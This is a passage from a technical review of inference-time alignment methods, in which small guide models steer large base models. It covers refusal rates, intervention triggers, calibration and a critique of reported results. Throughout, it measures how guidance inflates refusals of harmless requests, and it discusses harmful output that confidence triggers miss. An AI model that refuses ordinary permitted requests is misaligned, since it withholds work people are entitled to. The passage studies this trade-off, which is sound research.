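AlignBeam raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama base model's refusal rate from 10.0% to 26.0% on a second set of harmless requests, and from 5.6% to 40.0% on XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution. XSTest also includes some requests that a model should refuse, so some of the added refusals on it may be correct. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama and the same guide, refusals on OR-Bench-Hard rose from 8.2% to 30.2%.

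Weaker guides lead a model to refuse fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones. Chawla and colleagues steered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with two aligned guides. With a 7-billion-parameter guide, the model refused 94.6% of HarmBench-Standard requests and 41.1% of the harmless OR-Bench-Hard ones. With a 0.5-billion-parameter guide, it refused 70.7% of the harmful requests and 62.8% of the harmless ones. This is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on a very small guide, because such a guide may cause frequent refusals without reliably distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

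AlignBeam appeared to have almost no effect on skill. The mathematics model's score on word problems went from 77.0% to 76.6%, and a medical model's score went from 13.1% to 12.7%. But Chawla and colleagues measured skill with a single beam, no judge and a more permissive instruction to the guide, whereas they measured safety with three beams and a judge, so it is unknown how well the safer configuration solves problems. The medical score was also too low to begin with to reveal much loss.

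### Raising the guide's weight

The closest counterpart to comparing timid and aggressive robots is to change the guide's weight and measure the result. Chawla and colleagues did this with the Llama base model, again counting refusal phrases. In terms of α, the large model's weight, they found:

| α during the first six tokens | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench-Standard (harmful) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | XSTest (mostly caution) |
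|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model alone | 17.5% | 13.8% | 15.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.90 | 41.2% | 28.1% | 17.8% | 5.6% |
| 0.75 | 81.0% | 59.9% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| 0.50 | 94.4% | 80.2% | 20.2% | 24.4% |
| 0.25 | 93.5% | 80.8% | 19.2% | 24.0% |

Refusals rose steeply until the guide had half the weight and then levelled off, as a weighted vote should produce. Suppose the guide gives a refusing token a probability of 0.9, the large model gives a complying token 0.5, and each gives the other's choice a probability near zero. The refusing token wins whenever α, the large model's weight, is below 0.64, and lowering α further doesn't change the result. A robot arm would move a little closer to the person's direction with every reduction in α.

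The XSTest column deserves caution because the main experiment used the same settings as the 0.50 row but found 40.0% instead of 24.4%. Repeated runs with different random seeds varied by less than that.

The number of guided tokens is another measure of the guide's influence. With α at 0.15, guiding three tokens raised refusals on AdvBench to 92.7%, and guiding 20 raised them only to 97.3%. Going from three to 20 tokens also raised refusals of harmless OR-Bench-Hard requests from 22.7% to 32.4%, so on these two tests the extra guidance increased the rate of wrong refusals more than the rate of correct ones.

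The trade-off is more gradual in proxy tuning. Liu and colleagues multiplied the difference between the small models by a factor β′ between 0.2 and 2.0 and asked the misleading questions again. Answers became more truthful as β′ increased across the whole range, but they were most informative at 0.4, probably because stronger guidance made the model decline to answer more often. No single weight was best on every measure in either experiment.

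### Cost per token

The methods differ widely in how many predictions they need for each token of the final answer:

| Method | Large-model predictions | Small-model predictions | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy tuning and emulated fine-tuning | 1 | 2 | 1.5 times (70 billion parameters), 2.4 times (13 billion) |
| Byte-level proxy tuning | about 4.5 | about 9 | – |
| Weak-to-strong search, 16 candidates | 16 | 32 | – |
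| AlignBeam, three beams | 3 | up to 3, for the first six tokens only | 4.6 to 6.6 times, including the judge |

The byte-level figures follow from the average length of an English token, about 4.5 characters, because the system predicts each byte separately. AlignBeam with a single beam and no judge takes about twice as long as the large model alone and, according to Chawla and colleagues, keeps about 80% of the safety gain.

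Most of proxy tuning's delay comes from running the three models one after another. Liu and colleagues found that running them at the same time on three processors took about as long as running a directly tuned model on one. Mitchell and colleagues saved time with speculative decoding, in which the guide writes several tokens ahead and the two base models check the whole block at once. The system keeps the tokens up to the first one that the full combination would have chosen differently, then continues from there. This raised the speed of a 70-billion-parameter combination from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing its output. The directly aligned 70-billion-parameter model produced 9.3 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

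Speculative decoding saves so much time because the guide and the combination agree on most tokens. The large base model often agrees with the combination too. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, proxy tuning changed the base model's top-ranked token at only 13.5% of positions in arithmetic solutions and 24.6% in the toxicity test, most often near the start of an answer. But guiding only the first few tokens had limited success, because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly once the guidance stopped.

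## Language-model experiments: intervening only at some tokens

Proxy tuning runs all three models at every step, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it left the large model's top-ranked token unchanged at at least three-quarters of positions. A system that could predict where the guide matters could run the large model alone at all other positions.

### Nudging

Fei and colleagues looked for such a predictor in the large model's probabilities. They had large aligned models write answers, then checked how the matching base model ranked each token. They called a position alignment-related if the aligned model's token was not among the base model's top three. On arithmetic word problems, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model assigned its top token a probability below 0.5 at over 80% of these positions, but at only 11% of positions overall. The base model's uncertainty is therefore a fairly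 good sign that alignment training would have changed the token.

Their method, Nudging, works as follows:

1. The large base model writes alone as long as its top probability stays at or above a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. When the probability falls below the threshold, the guide reads the text so far and drafts up to 16 tokens.
3. If the guide's draft finishes the answer, the system keeps all of it and stops. Otherwise it keeps only the first word, and the large model resumes.

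The large model's weight, α, is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Dragan and Srinivasa's aggressive rule has the same form, because the robot takes over once its confidence passes a minimum. The guide supplies whole words because, when it supplied only the token "Sure", the large model sometimes added "ly", and answers that began with "Surely" were usually worse.

Fei and colleagues report all four scores needed for a full comparison. These are averages over 11 benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge:

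| Family (large model, guide) | Large base alone | Guide alone | Combination | Large, directly aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70 billion, 7 billion) | 33.8% | 42.5% | 57.9% | 56.7% |
| Gemma 2 (27 billion, 2 billion) | 12.4% | 55.7% | 70.3% | 74.4% |
| OLMo (7 billion, 1 billion) | 28.9% | 31.3% | 40.8% | 39.2% |

The combination beat both of its parts by a wide margin in every model family. In most tests, only about 10% of the final tokens came from the guide, and for Gemma 2 only about 5%. Most of the guide's tokens were formatting or linking words, such as "Great", "1." or "Here".

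Two puzzles helped the combination look as good as direct alignment. In one, the model must join the last letters of several words. Gemma 2 alone solved 6.7% of these and its guide alone solved 4.7%, but together they solved 86.0%, more than the directly aligned model's 82.0%. In the other, the model must say whether a coin is still heads up after several people have or haven't flipped it, and the large aligned models tended to answer that the chance was 50%. Without these two puzzles, the Llama 2 combination still does very well for a method with no training, averaging 60.0% compared with 61.6% for the directly aligned model.

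Nudging also beat proxy tuning on average in all three families, by 5 to 10 percentage points. For Gemma 2, about half of that lead came from the last-letter puzzle, and proxy tuning did better on all three sets of arithmetic problems. Fei and colleagues also limited proxy tuning to tokens that all three models ranked in their top 100, which may have weakened it. Nudging's advantage in speed is clearer. It ran about 15% slower than the large Llama 2 model alone, whereas Liu and colleagues measured a 50% slowdown for proxy tuning at that size.

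Making the guide larger hardly improved the results, but making the base model larger improved them a lot. This supports the view that the guide mainly supplies a way of answering. The results also changed little for thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5.

The method can fail when a word inserted by the guide leads the large model away from a good answer. Fei and colleagues asked for a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. Without the guide, the large Llama 2 and Gemma 2 models made a partial attempt, but once the guide had inserted "You", they continued with an ordinary compliment. The OLMo base model was uncertain at every token, so its guide wrote the whole answer, which was wrong.

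### Intervention rate and performance

Nudging uses the guide's word whenever the large model is uncertain, even if the guide is uncertain too. To see how often this causes problems, Gan and colleagues tested Nudging with nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on six benchmarks. Some pairs did much better than the large base model alone, and others did much worse. A Qwen guide made a Qwen base model worse on all six benchmarks, while Llama and Gemma guides worked about as well with base models from other families as with those from their own.

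Pairs with higher intervention rates tended to score worse. The correlation was statistically significant on the benchmarks GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), TruthfulQA (misleading questions) and XSTest. As a rough rule, results were poor when the guide intervened at more than 20% of tokens, though this threshold varied by benchmark.

Gan and colleagues explain this as a cascade. Where the large model is uncertain, the guide may be just as uncertain and supply a bad token. The large model then has to continue from a mistake, which makes it more uncertain and leads to more interventions. In their example, the intervention rate reaches 28% when the guide writes a plus sign where the sum needs a minus, compared with 12% when it writes the correct sign.

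The evidence for the cascade is correlational. Hard questions could make the large model uncertain and also make the answers wrong, without either causing the other. There were only nine pairs, and they aren't independent because they shared a few guides and base models. Qwen guides accounted for many of the high rates, and those guides may have done badly for an unrelated reason.

A comparison within Gan and colleagues' data is more telling, because it holds the large model, the questions and the threshold constant and changes only the guide:

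| Test | Gemma with Llama guide: intervention rate | Score | Gemma with Qwen guide: intervention rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 10.0% | 0.59 | 23.5% | 0.50 |
| TruthfulQA | 16.6% | 0.48 | 30.9% | 0.44 |
| XSTest | 22.9% | 0.90 | 35.4% | 0.47 |

The trigger depends only on the large model's top probability, so the guide can affect the rate only through the words it adds to the text. The Qwen guide's words made Gemma more uncertain afterwards, or made its answers shorter, which would also raise the rate if most of the uncertainty comes at the start. The feedback is therefore probably real, but errors may not be the cause, since an unfamiliar style could make a model uncertain even if every word were correct.

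Gan and colleagues did not run a direct test, which would involve stopping an answer at an uncertain position, adding a good word to one copy and a bad word to another, and counting the later interventions in each.

They tested whether the high rate was itself the problem by rejecting all further guidance once the rate passed 15%. This made all four pairs they tried on GSM8K worse. Gemma with the Qwen guide fell from 0.54 to 0.46, and Gemma with the Llama guide fell from 0.67 to 0.58. The Llama guide's average rate was already below 15%, but the rate can pass 15% early in an answer even if the average for the whole answer is lower. With 100 questions per pair, a fall of 0.08 is only eight questions, but all four pairs got worse. A high rate therefore looks like a symptom of poor guidance, and limiting it also removes useful guidance.

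The rate is still a useful warning sign, because a developer can measure it on a few prompts without knowing the right answers. Gan and colleagues also tested whether poor results came from the two models ranking different tokens highly. They found no significant correlation, but with nine pairs a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

### BlendIn's weights

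Gan and colleagues' remedy, BlendIn, keeps Nudging's trigger but averages the two models' probabilities when the trigger fires. Let $p_L$ be the large model's top probability, $p_G$ the guide's top probability, and $P_L(t_G)$ the probability that the large model gives to the guide's favourite token. With α as the large model's weight, their formula becomes

$$\alpha = \frac{p_L}{p_L+p_G} - 0.1\,P_L(t_G)$$

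The large model's weight is its share of the two models' combined confidence, minus a small amount if that model already gives some support to the guide's choice. The system then picks the token with the highest blended probability.

Suppose the large model gives its top token a probability of 0.3 and the guide's top token 0.1, while the guide gives its own top token 0.6 and the large model's 0.05. Then α is 0.33 − 0.01, or about 0.32. The guide's top token gets a blended probability of 0.68 × 0.6 + 0.32 × 0.1 = 0.44, and the large model's gets 0.13. The guide's token wins, as it would under Nudging.

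This will happen often. If each model gives the other's favourite token almost no probability, the two tokens' blended probabilities are roughly in the ratio $p_G^2$ to $p_L^2$. The more confident model's favourite therefore always has the higher blended probability, and BlendIn acts as a switch between the models even though it averages their probabilities. Its output differs from Nudging's mainly when the guide is even less confident than the large model, or when both models give a fair amount of probability to a token that neither ranks first.

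### Checking BlendIn's results

Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50% over Nudging. That figure comes from Gemma with the Llama guide, which rose from 0.10 to 0.15 on 100 XSTest prompts, a difference of five prompts. On the full test set, the same pair scored 0.90 with both methods.

The experiments compared BlendIn with Nudging using three model pairs on the full versions of three benchmarks. The two methods had the same score to two decimal places in six of the nine comparisons. In the other three, BlendIn was ahead by 0.01 or 0.02, a relative gain of at most 4%. The margins of error were ±0.034 on TruthfulQA and ±0.062 on XSTest. One would expect these results if the two methods usually chose the same token.

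Some combinations also scored lower than one of their models did alone. In the tests with 100 prompts, Gemma with the Qwen guide scored 0.42 on TruthfulQA under BlendIn, while the guide alone scored 0.48. One of the large base models scored 0.58 without guidance, higher than any of the six BlendIn pairs, which scored at most 0.51.

On XSTest, the Llama and Gemma guides scored 0.94 and 0.96 alone, but the same-family pairs that used them scored 0.12 and 0.14. The directly aligned large models scored only 0.15 and 0.14. A fully aligned 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be so much worse than its 1-billion-parameter relative, so the guides were probably scored by a different standard from everything else.

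Scores for the same pair also differ between tables. These are BlendIn's results for Llama with the Qwen guide at the default settings:

| Test | 100 prompts | Full test set | Full test set, in the test of different settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| XSTest | 0.04 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The last two columns should match, because they come from the same models, prompts and settings, and the system always picks the most likely token. Gan and colleagues do not explain why they differ. In the test of different settings, a fixed equal blend also beat the automatic weight on GSM8K (0.28 against 0.12) and TruthfulQA (0.42 against 0.30), and tied with it on XSTest.

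BlendIn's formula therefore has little support. The discrepancies also somewhat weaken the finding about intervention rates, because it comes from the same experiments. However, the large differences between guides are less likely to be an artefact than a gain of 0.01 is.

### MARA, which checks every token

All these interventions depend on the large model being uncertain. *Token-level Accept or Reject* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead has the guide check every token. The guide, MARA, is a network of about 4 million parameters that cannot write text. It reads the large model's internal state and checks the large model's candidate tokens, starting with the most likely, until it accepts one. If it rejects every candidate, the system uses the last one.

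Zhang and colleagues trained MARA by reinforcement learning, using one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. They tested it on Llama and Mistral models that already followed instructions, so the results concern improving partly aligned models rather than base models. In one test, MARA accepted the large model's first choice for 66% to 74% of tokens, depending on the sampling settings.

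MARA made the Mistral models much less harmful but usually less helpful too. The balance depended on how MARA was trained. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only to avoid harm, the second version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model lost almost every helpfulness comparison on one test to the same model without MARA.

### TUSA, which asks whether the guide is confident

Zhu and colleagues reused MARA's guide and measured how certain it was, using entropy:

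$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\log p(a)$$

Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and highest when all options are equally likely. For a choice between accepting and rejecting, the maximum is ln 2, or about 0.693. The guide's entropy was close to this maximum on both harmful and ordinary prompts, and it stayed high throughout the answers, so many of its decisions were nearly random. Its training may partly explain this, since the algorithm Zhang and colleagues used rewards a policy for keeping its entropy high.

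Zhu and colleagues' method, TUSA, lets this guide intervene only at some tokens. It multiplies two quantities:

$$\text{score} = (\ln 2 - H)\times S$$

The first factor is the guide's confidence, which is zero at a 50:50 split, 0.005 when the guide is 55% sure, and 0.368 when it is 90% sure. *S* is the token's informativeness, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is low for tokens that appear in most documents, such as "the", and high for rare ones, such as "trafficking".

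TUSA lets the guide intervene when the score reaches a set multiple of its average over the last ten tokens. Otherwise, it keeps the large model's token. Across five large models and five benchmarks, TUSA let the guide intervene at about 52% of tokens on average. Skipping intervention at the rest saved almost no time, because running the large model took up 94% of each step.

This gate is less strict than the paper's title, *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, suggests. The threshold is a multiple of recent scores, and Zhu and colleagues usually set that multiple at 0.6 or below on the safety benchmarks. If the last ten scores were all 0.002 and the multiple is 0.5, a token with a score of 0.001 would open the gate, although that score indicates almost no preference either way. The rule selects tokens where the guide is relatively certain, but its certainty at those tokens may still be low.

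It also isn't clear that confidence matters most. When Zhu and colleagues scored tokens by confidence alone, the improvement over MARA fell from 4.5–11.0 points to 0–4.5. They did not test informativeness alone. A filter that favors rare words can also miss "not" and "never", which are common but can reverse the meaning of an answer. Zhu and colleagues expect a very confident guide to overcome the low informativeness of such words, but that may not happen often with a guide as uncertain as this one.

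Choosing the tokens well mattered. On the three safety benchmarks, TUSA beat a version that guided the same share of tokens at random by an average of 6.0 to 12.2 points. It beat MARA, which guides every token, by an average of only about 3 to 7 points, so guiding a random share of tokens is probably less safe than guiding all of them.

### The measured cost of ceding authority

TUSA's largest gain over MARA was 15.6 points, for the first Mistral model on the SafeRLHF benchmark. An answer had to be both more helpful and less harmful to count as a win, though Zhu and colleagues describe the result as a gain in safety preference. TUSA won on 61 prompts, lost on 30 and tied on 108. On harmlessness alone, it won on 94 and lost on 105, so the gain came entirely from helpfulness.

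The same pattern runs through the Mistral results. In the table below, each figure is the percentage of prompts on which the first-named system won minus the percentage on which it lost:

| Benchmark and Mistral version | MARA vs. no guidance: helpfulness | Harmlessness | TUSA vs. MARA: helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeRLHF, v0.1 | −16.6 | +28.7 | +36.2 | −5.5 |
| SafeRLHF, v0.2 | −20.6 | +30.2 | +13.6 | +4.5 |
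| SafeRLHF, v0.3 | −17.4 | +50.8 | +6.0 | −1.5 |
| BeaverTails, v0.1 | −2.7 | +37.2 | +28.3 | −11.6 |
| BeaverTails, v0.2 | +9.4 | +19.3 | +28.9 | −19.6 |
| BeaverTails, v0.3 | −2.3 | +34.7 | +7.1 | −10.1 |
| HarmfulQA, v0.1 | −22.8 | +43.4 | +17.2 | −7.2 |
| HarmfulQA, v0.2 | −31.6 | +41.6 | +11.9 | −6.4 |
| HarmfulQA, v0.3 | −42.6 | +64.8 | +9.0 | −5.7 |

Guiding every token mostly made answers less harmful but also less helpful. TUSA returned about 40% of the tokens to the large model, which made answers more helpful but also more harmful. TUSA was more helpful than MARA in all nine comparisons and more harmful in eight. The differences in harmlessness on SafeRLHF are small enough to be chance, but all three drops on BeaverTails, which has 700 prompts, are too large for that.

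The trade-off did not appear with the two Llama models. With them, TUSA was less harmful than MARA in five of six comparisons and usually slightly more helpful. So the trade-off depends on the large model, and a developer would have to measure it for each one. TUSA was also usually safer than no guidance. For example, it improved the first Mistral model's harmlessness by 23 to 36 points over the unguided version.

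All these figures come from the same scoring models that Zhang and colleagues had used to train the guide, so the guide may have learned their quirks. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 rejudge one comparison, for the first Mistral model on SafeRLHF. GPT-4 also rated TUSA more helpful than MARA and slightly more harmful, though both differences were smaller (+25.8 and −2.0).

### Sparse junction steering

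An experimenter can also hold the pair of models fixed and vary the share of guided tokens. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, did this with a guide that gives each possible next token a value *V*, an estimate of how good the finished answer will be. Their method works as follows:

1. The large model predicts the next token, and the system calculates the entropy of that prediction.
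2. If the entropy is below a threshold, the large model chooses the token alone.
3. If it is above the threshold, the guide scores the large model's ten most likely tokens. The system multiplies each token's probability by $e^{V}$, normalises the results and samples from them.

The best threshold was usually around 1.0, which is the entropy of a model split evenly between two or three tokens. In most settings, answers were best when the guide affected 20% to 80% of tokens. Guiding more than that didn't improve the answers further and sometimes made them worse. For Qwen3 base models, guiding 20% to 40% of tokens was enough to match the developers' aligned versions on most benchmarks. Llama base models matched their aligned versions only on safety, and remained worse on helpfulness and honesty because their text was less fluent.

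This range is compatible with Gan and colleagues' warning about rates above 20%, because the two percentages measure different things. Gan and colleagues kept the threshold fixed and compared pairs of models, so a high rate indicated a pair that worked badly. Hu and colleagues changed the threshold for a given pair, so they controlled the rate. The interventions also differed, in that Nudging replaces the large model's word outright, while Hu and colleagues' guide only adjusts the probabilities of tokens the large model already favours.

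Hu and colleagues' experiment is therefore better evidence that too much guidance can do harm. When every token was guided, stronger guidance sometimes made answers to ordinary requests worse. Guiding only the uncertain tokens let the system use stronger guidance and get better results. They suggest that guiding every token adds the guide's errors even where the large model needed no help.

Safety needed more guidance than helpfulness or honesty did. The best threshold stayed about the same, but harmful prompts made the large models more uncertain, so more tokens crossed it. This is encouraging for uncertainty-based triggers because guidance automatically increases on at least some dangerous requests.

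Hu and colleagues also compared entropy with other ways of choosing which tokens to guide. Random choice did worse throughout. Guiding only the first tokens of an answer, as AlignBeam does, was competitive on safety when few tokens were guided. Guiding more of them soon added little safety and made answers to ordinary requests worse. Triggers based on the model's attention patterns were less consistent than entropy.

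Most of these tests used a guide as large as the model it guided, so they are better evidence about when to intervene than about how weak a guide can be. In the tests with a smaller guide, a 4-billion-parameter model guided models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and a 3-billion-parameter model guided one of 8 billion. Guidance still worked well, and the best share of tokens to guide was often lower, possibly because a less reliable guide has fewer useful corrections to make.

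The model that judged the answers came from the same series as the model that trained the guide, so its judgements may have been biased towards guided answers. Hu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with GPT-4o as the judge and found similar trends.

### Whose uncertainty should decide

Nudging, BlendIn and sparse junction steering all intervene when the large model is uncertain. TUSA depends on the guide's confidence instead. The two triggers agree when exactly one model is confident in the way each expects, but they differ in the other cases:

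| Large model | Guide | Trigger: large model uncertain | Trigger: guide confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Confident | Guide intervenes | Guide intervenes |
| Uncertain | Uncertain | Guide intervenes | Large model decides |
| Confident | Uncertain | Large model decides | Large model decides |
| Confident | Confident | Large model decides | Guide intervenes |

When both models are uncertain, a trigger based on the large model's uncertainty brings in a guide that may be even less accurate. Gan and colleagues think their cascades begin in this situation. A trigger based on the guide's confidence avoids that problem, provided that confidence is a good indicator of accuracy. A small guide can be confidently wrong about a fact that the large model would get right, and its intervention would then make a correct answer wrong.

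The triggers also require different amounts of computation. Nudging uses the large model's probabilities, which are available anyway, so it can leave the guide idle most of the time. A trigger based on the guide's confidence requires running the guide at every token. That hardly matters for MARA's tiny network, whose confidence check took less than 2% of TUSA's running time, but with a guide of several billion parameters it would remove much of the saving in computation.

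Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested the other's trigger, so the two have no direct comparison. Gan and colleagues came closest to combining them. At uncertain positions, they accepted the guide's token only if the guide was more confident than the large model and the large model also ranked that token highly. When Gemma was paired with a guide from its own family, this lowered the GSM8K score from 0.66 to 0.41, and results on other pairs and tests were also mostly worse than Nudging's. Because both conditions were applied together, the loss may have come from the second, which rejects the guide's token where the two models disagree most.

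The last row of the table matters most for safety. If the large model gives a harmful token high probability, Nudging never uses the guide, even when the guide would give a refusal high probability. Even in Fei and colleagues' analysis of ordinary word problems, the base model's top probability was 0.5 or higher at up to a fifth of the alignment-related positions. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens may strongly affect the rest of the answer.

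## Confident errors and opposed goals

Most arbitration rules rest on the assumption that a confident policy is usually right. Dragan and Srinivasa's robot gains authority as its confidence rises, and under Nudging and BlendIn the large language model writes without the guide model whenever it is confident enough. If the threshold is 0.4, the guide never checks a harmful token that the large model predicts with a probability of 0.9.

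The threshold would have to be above 0.9 to bring in the guide at such a token, far outside the range in which Fei and colleagues got consistently strong results. A threshold high enough to catch harmful tokens that the capable model is confident about would therefore probably make ordinary answers worse.

Nudging also depends on the base model being well calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 90% of the tokens it predicts with a probability of 0.9 should be correct. But for a base model, "correct" means that the token matches how such a text would continue, so good calibration doesn't make the output harmless. A hateful rant usually stays hateful, and a perfectly calibrated base model will confidently predict more hate.

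### Do harmful choices happen at uncertain tokens?

The reply to this argument is that misaligned choices tend to come where the large model is uncertain. A harmful request can lead to instructions, a refusal or a change of subject, so several next tokens are plausible. The guide also doesn't have to catch the harmful token itself, because changing an earlier word may be enough. Suppose an answer passes *n* points at which a different word would have turned it into a refusal, and the large model is uncertain at each of them with an independent probability *q*. The chance that the guide never gets to intervene at any of them is

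$$(1-q)^n$$

With *q* = 0.3, this is 70% for one such point, 17% for five and 3% for ten. But treating the points as independent is optimistic. Once an answer opens with "Sure, here are the steps", each further step becomes more predictable, so a system that misses the first chance will probably miss later ones too.

The best-known support for the reply is Fei and colleagues' finding that the base model was usually uncertain where alignment changed the token. Where its top probability was below 0.1, its first choice differed from the aligned model's over 90% of the time. But this evidence comes from arithmetic word problems, where alignment mostly changes style. Uncertainty about whether to begin with "Great, let's" doesn't show that a base model would be unsure whether to explain how to make a weapon. Fei and colleagues did find that nudged models answered dangerous prompts more safely than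 base models alone, so the trigger must catch a good deal of harm. Their average safety ratings don't show how much of the remaining harm came from confident tokens.

Hu and colleagues tested harmful requests more directly and found that entropy was the best of their triggers. They compared the triggers on 100 harmful prompts with models of 1 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the measure was again an average score. An average can rise a lot even if some harmful answers contain no uncertain token, and they did not count such answers.

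*Safety Instincts* (2025) offers partial support from four models that already had alignment training. In 1,000 jailbreak attempts on these models, it found that harmful answers had a higher average entropy than refusals, by 0.37 to 0.68. But an aligned model has learned to refuse, so a harmful answer goes against its training, which is not the case for a base model. Refusals are also formulaic, which lowers their entropy regardless of what the model has learned about harm. And the average over a whole answer can be high even if entropy was low at the one token where the answer could have become a refusal.

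The opposite claim has no better support. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026), Gan, Li and Luo, who earlier designed BlendIn, argue that specialised models often write harmful text confidently, for example when a coding model produces malware. They say uncertainty triggers miss a "non-negligible fraction" of such text, but they give no figure.

An experimenter could fairly easily measure how often a confidence threshold misses chances to refuse. They would collect harmful answers from a large base model, run the guide over every token, and mark the positions where the guide prefers a refusal. The threshold misses a chance wherever the large model's top probability at a marked position is above it. The trigger could not prevent the harmful answers that have no marked position below the threshold, and their share of all the answers collected measures the remaining harm.

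### Alignment training makes models overconfident

A trigger based on the guide's confidence, like TUSA's, could in principle catch a harmful token generated with high confidence. But the guide's confidence would need to be well calibrated, and alignment training tends to damage calibration.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, put 22,267 factual questions to five base models and their aligned versions. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The table gives the share of wrong answers among those with a confidence of at least 0.95, calculated from their counts:

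| Model | Base: confident answers | Of these, wrong | Aligned: confident answers | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2,475 | 3.9% | 5,499 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,935 | 2.6% | 6,908 | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,444 | 2.6% | 5,592 | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1,746 | 3.2% | 5,326 | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 2,831 | 3.7% | 8,788 | 23.5% |

When the base models had a confidence of 0.95 or more, they were wrong about as often as that confidence implies. The aligned models were wrong three to ten times as often at that level, and they were that confident far more often, so they made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors. A stricter threshold helped little. When Huang and colleagues filtered one aligned model's answers by entropy, keeping at least 97% of the correct ones, they removed only 4.8% of the confident errors.

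They attribute most of the rise to the training rather than to the chat format, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. Their counts don't support this for every model. For Llama 3 8B, confident errors rose from 18 to 637 with the chat format but only to 108 without it. Prompting a guide with plain text might therefore make its confidence more reliable, but it might also weaken the behaviour the guide is meant to supply.

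Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, included models of the sizes that a guided pair would combine. They used expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into *M* groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_m-\mathrm{confidence}_m\big|$$

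Here *n<sub>m</sub>* is the number of predictions in group *m* and *N* is the total. On multiple-choice questions, the error was 17, 24 and 42 percentage points for small aligned models (4 to 8 billion parameters) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For the large base models of the same families (27 to 70 billion), it was 6, 4 and 10 points. So in a typical pair, the small aligned guide's confidence is less reliable than the large base model's.

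This is a problem for BlendIn, which sets its weights by comparing the two models' top probabilities as if they were on the same scale. Suppose the large model gives its top token a probability of 0.35 and is right 35% of the time, while the guide gives a different token 0.60 but is right only 30% of the time. BlendIn would usually pick the guide's token, although the large model's is more likely to be right.

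Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that aligned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when it comes from the user. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how they asked. During guided generation, the large model's words usually appear in the assistant's turn, so a guide may treat them as its own and accept them too readily, although nobody seems to have tested this. Methods such as AlignBeam, in which a judge rates finished answers, could take the simple precaution of presenting each answer as the user's text.

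The evidence for even smaller models is poor. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports that average token entropy was almost zero in 32 of 35 tests, whether the answers were right or wrong. But the tests covered only four small models, with 20 to 50 questions each. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the experiment's other results. In one example, a model answered "D" with an entropy of zero, yet five samples from it gave four different answers. That would be very unlikely if "D" had nearly all the probability.

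Retraining can repair some of the damage. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning cut calibration error from 14–20% to 2–7%. This would take less compute for a small guide than for a large model. The guide might still be poorly calibrated about harm, since a model can accurately judge how well it knows capital cities but misjudge how well it recognizes dangerous chemistry.

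### When the guide lacks expertise

A guide can also interfere with something the large model does well. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan and colleagues applied BlendIn to Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that on its own solved 79.0% of a set of word problems. It solved about 76% with guides from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, but 27.7% with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen guide.

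Most of that loss occurred because the guided system kept writing after the mathematics model had finished, not because the arithmetic was wrong. In 84.8% of the wrong answers, the correct number was somewhere in the text, but the scoring program took a later number as the answer. Gan and colleagues explain that the guide overrode the token with which a model ends its answer. The Llama guide did this just as often, in 99% of answers, yet accuracy hardly fell, so what the guide added after the answer evidently mattered more than whether it added anything.

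Gan and colleagues attribute the failure to the guide's lack of specialist knowledge, but this experiment is weak evidence for that because the solutions were often right. Their explanation also fits poorly with BlendIn's rule, which should leave any token unchanged if its probability is at least 0.4. They say the overridden stop tokens had a high probability, so either the mathematics model gave those tokens a lower probability than they suggest, or the software handled the model's stop signal wrongly.

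Their alternative, CREST, leaves the large model's token probabilities alone and changes its hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally on the way to each prediction. A setup stage runs once for each pair of models:

1. Both models read 100 prompts, half of them safe and half unsafe. From the paired hidden states, the system fits a linear map that translates the guide's states into the specialised model's. The two models can therefore come from different families.
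2. The specialised model begins to answer the prompts. The difference between its average hidden state on safe and unsafe ones gives a detection direction, and the midpoint between the two groups' scores gives a threshold τ.

For each new request, CREST then works as follows:

1. The specialised model writes the first few tokens alone (15 for code and mathematics, one for medicine).
2. The system compares the resulting hidden state with the detection direction and calculates a threat score *s* between 0 and 1. If *s* is below τ, the model continues without interference.
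3. Otherwise, the guide reads the request with a safety instruction in front of it, and separately reads what the specialised model has written. The difference between the guide's two hidden states gives a direction towards a safer answer.
4. The system translates this direction and adds it to one layer of the specialised model for the next 50 tokens. The strength is a set maximum multiplied by $1/(1+e^{-10(s-\tau)})$, so it starts at half the maximum when *s* equals τ.
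5. The specialised model finishes the answer alone.

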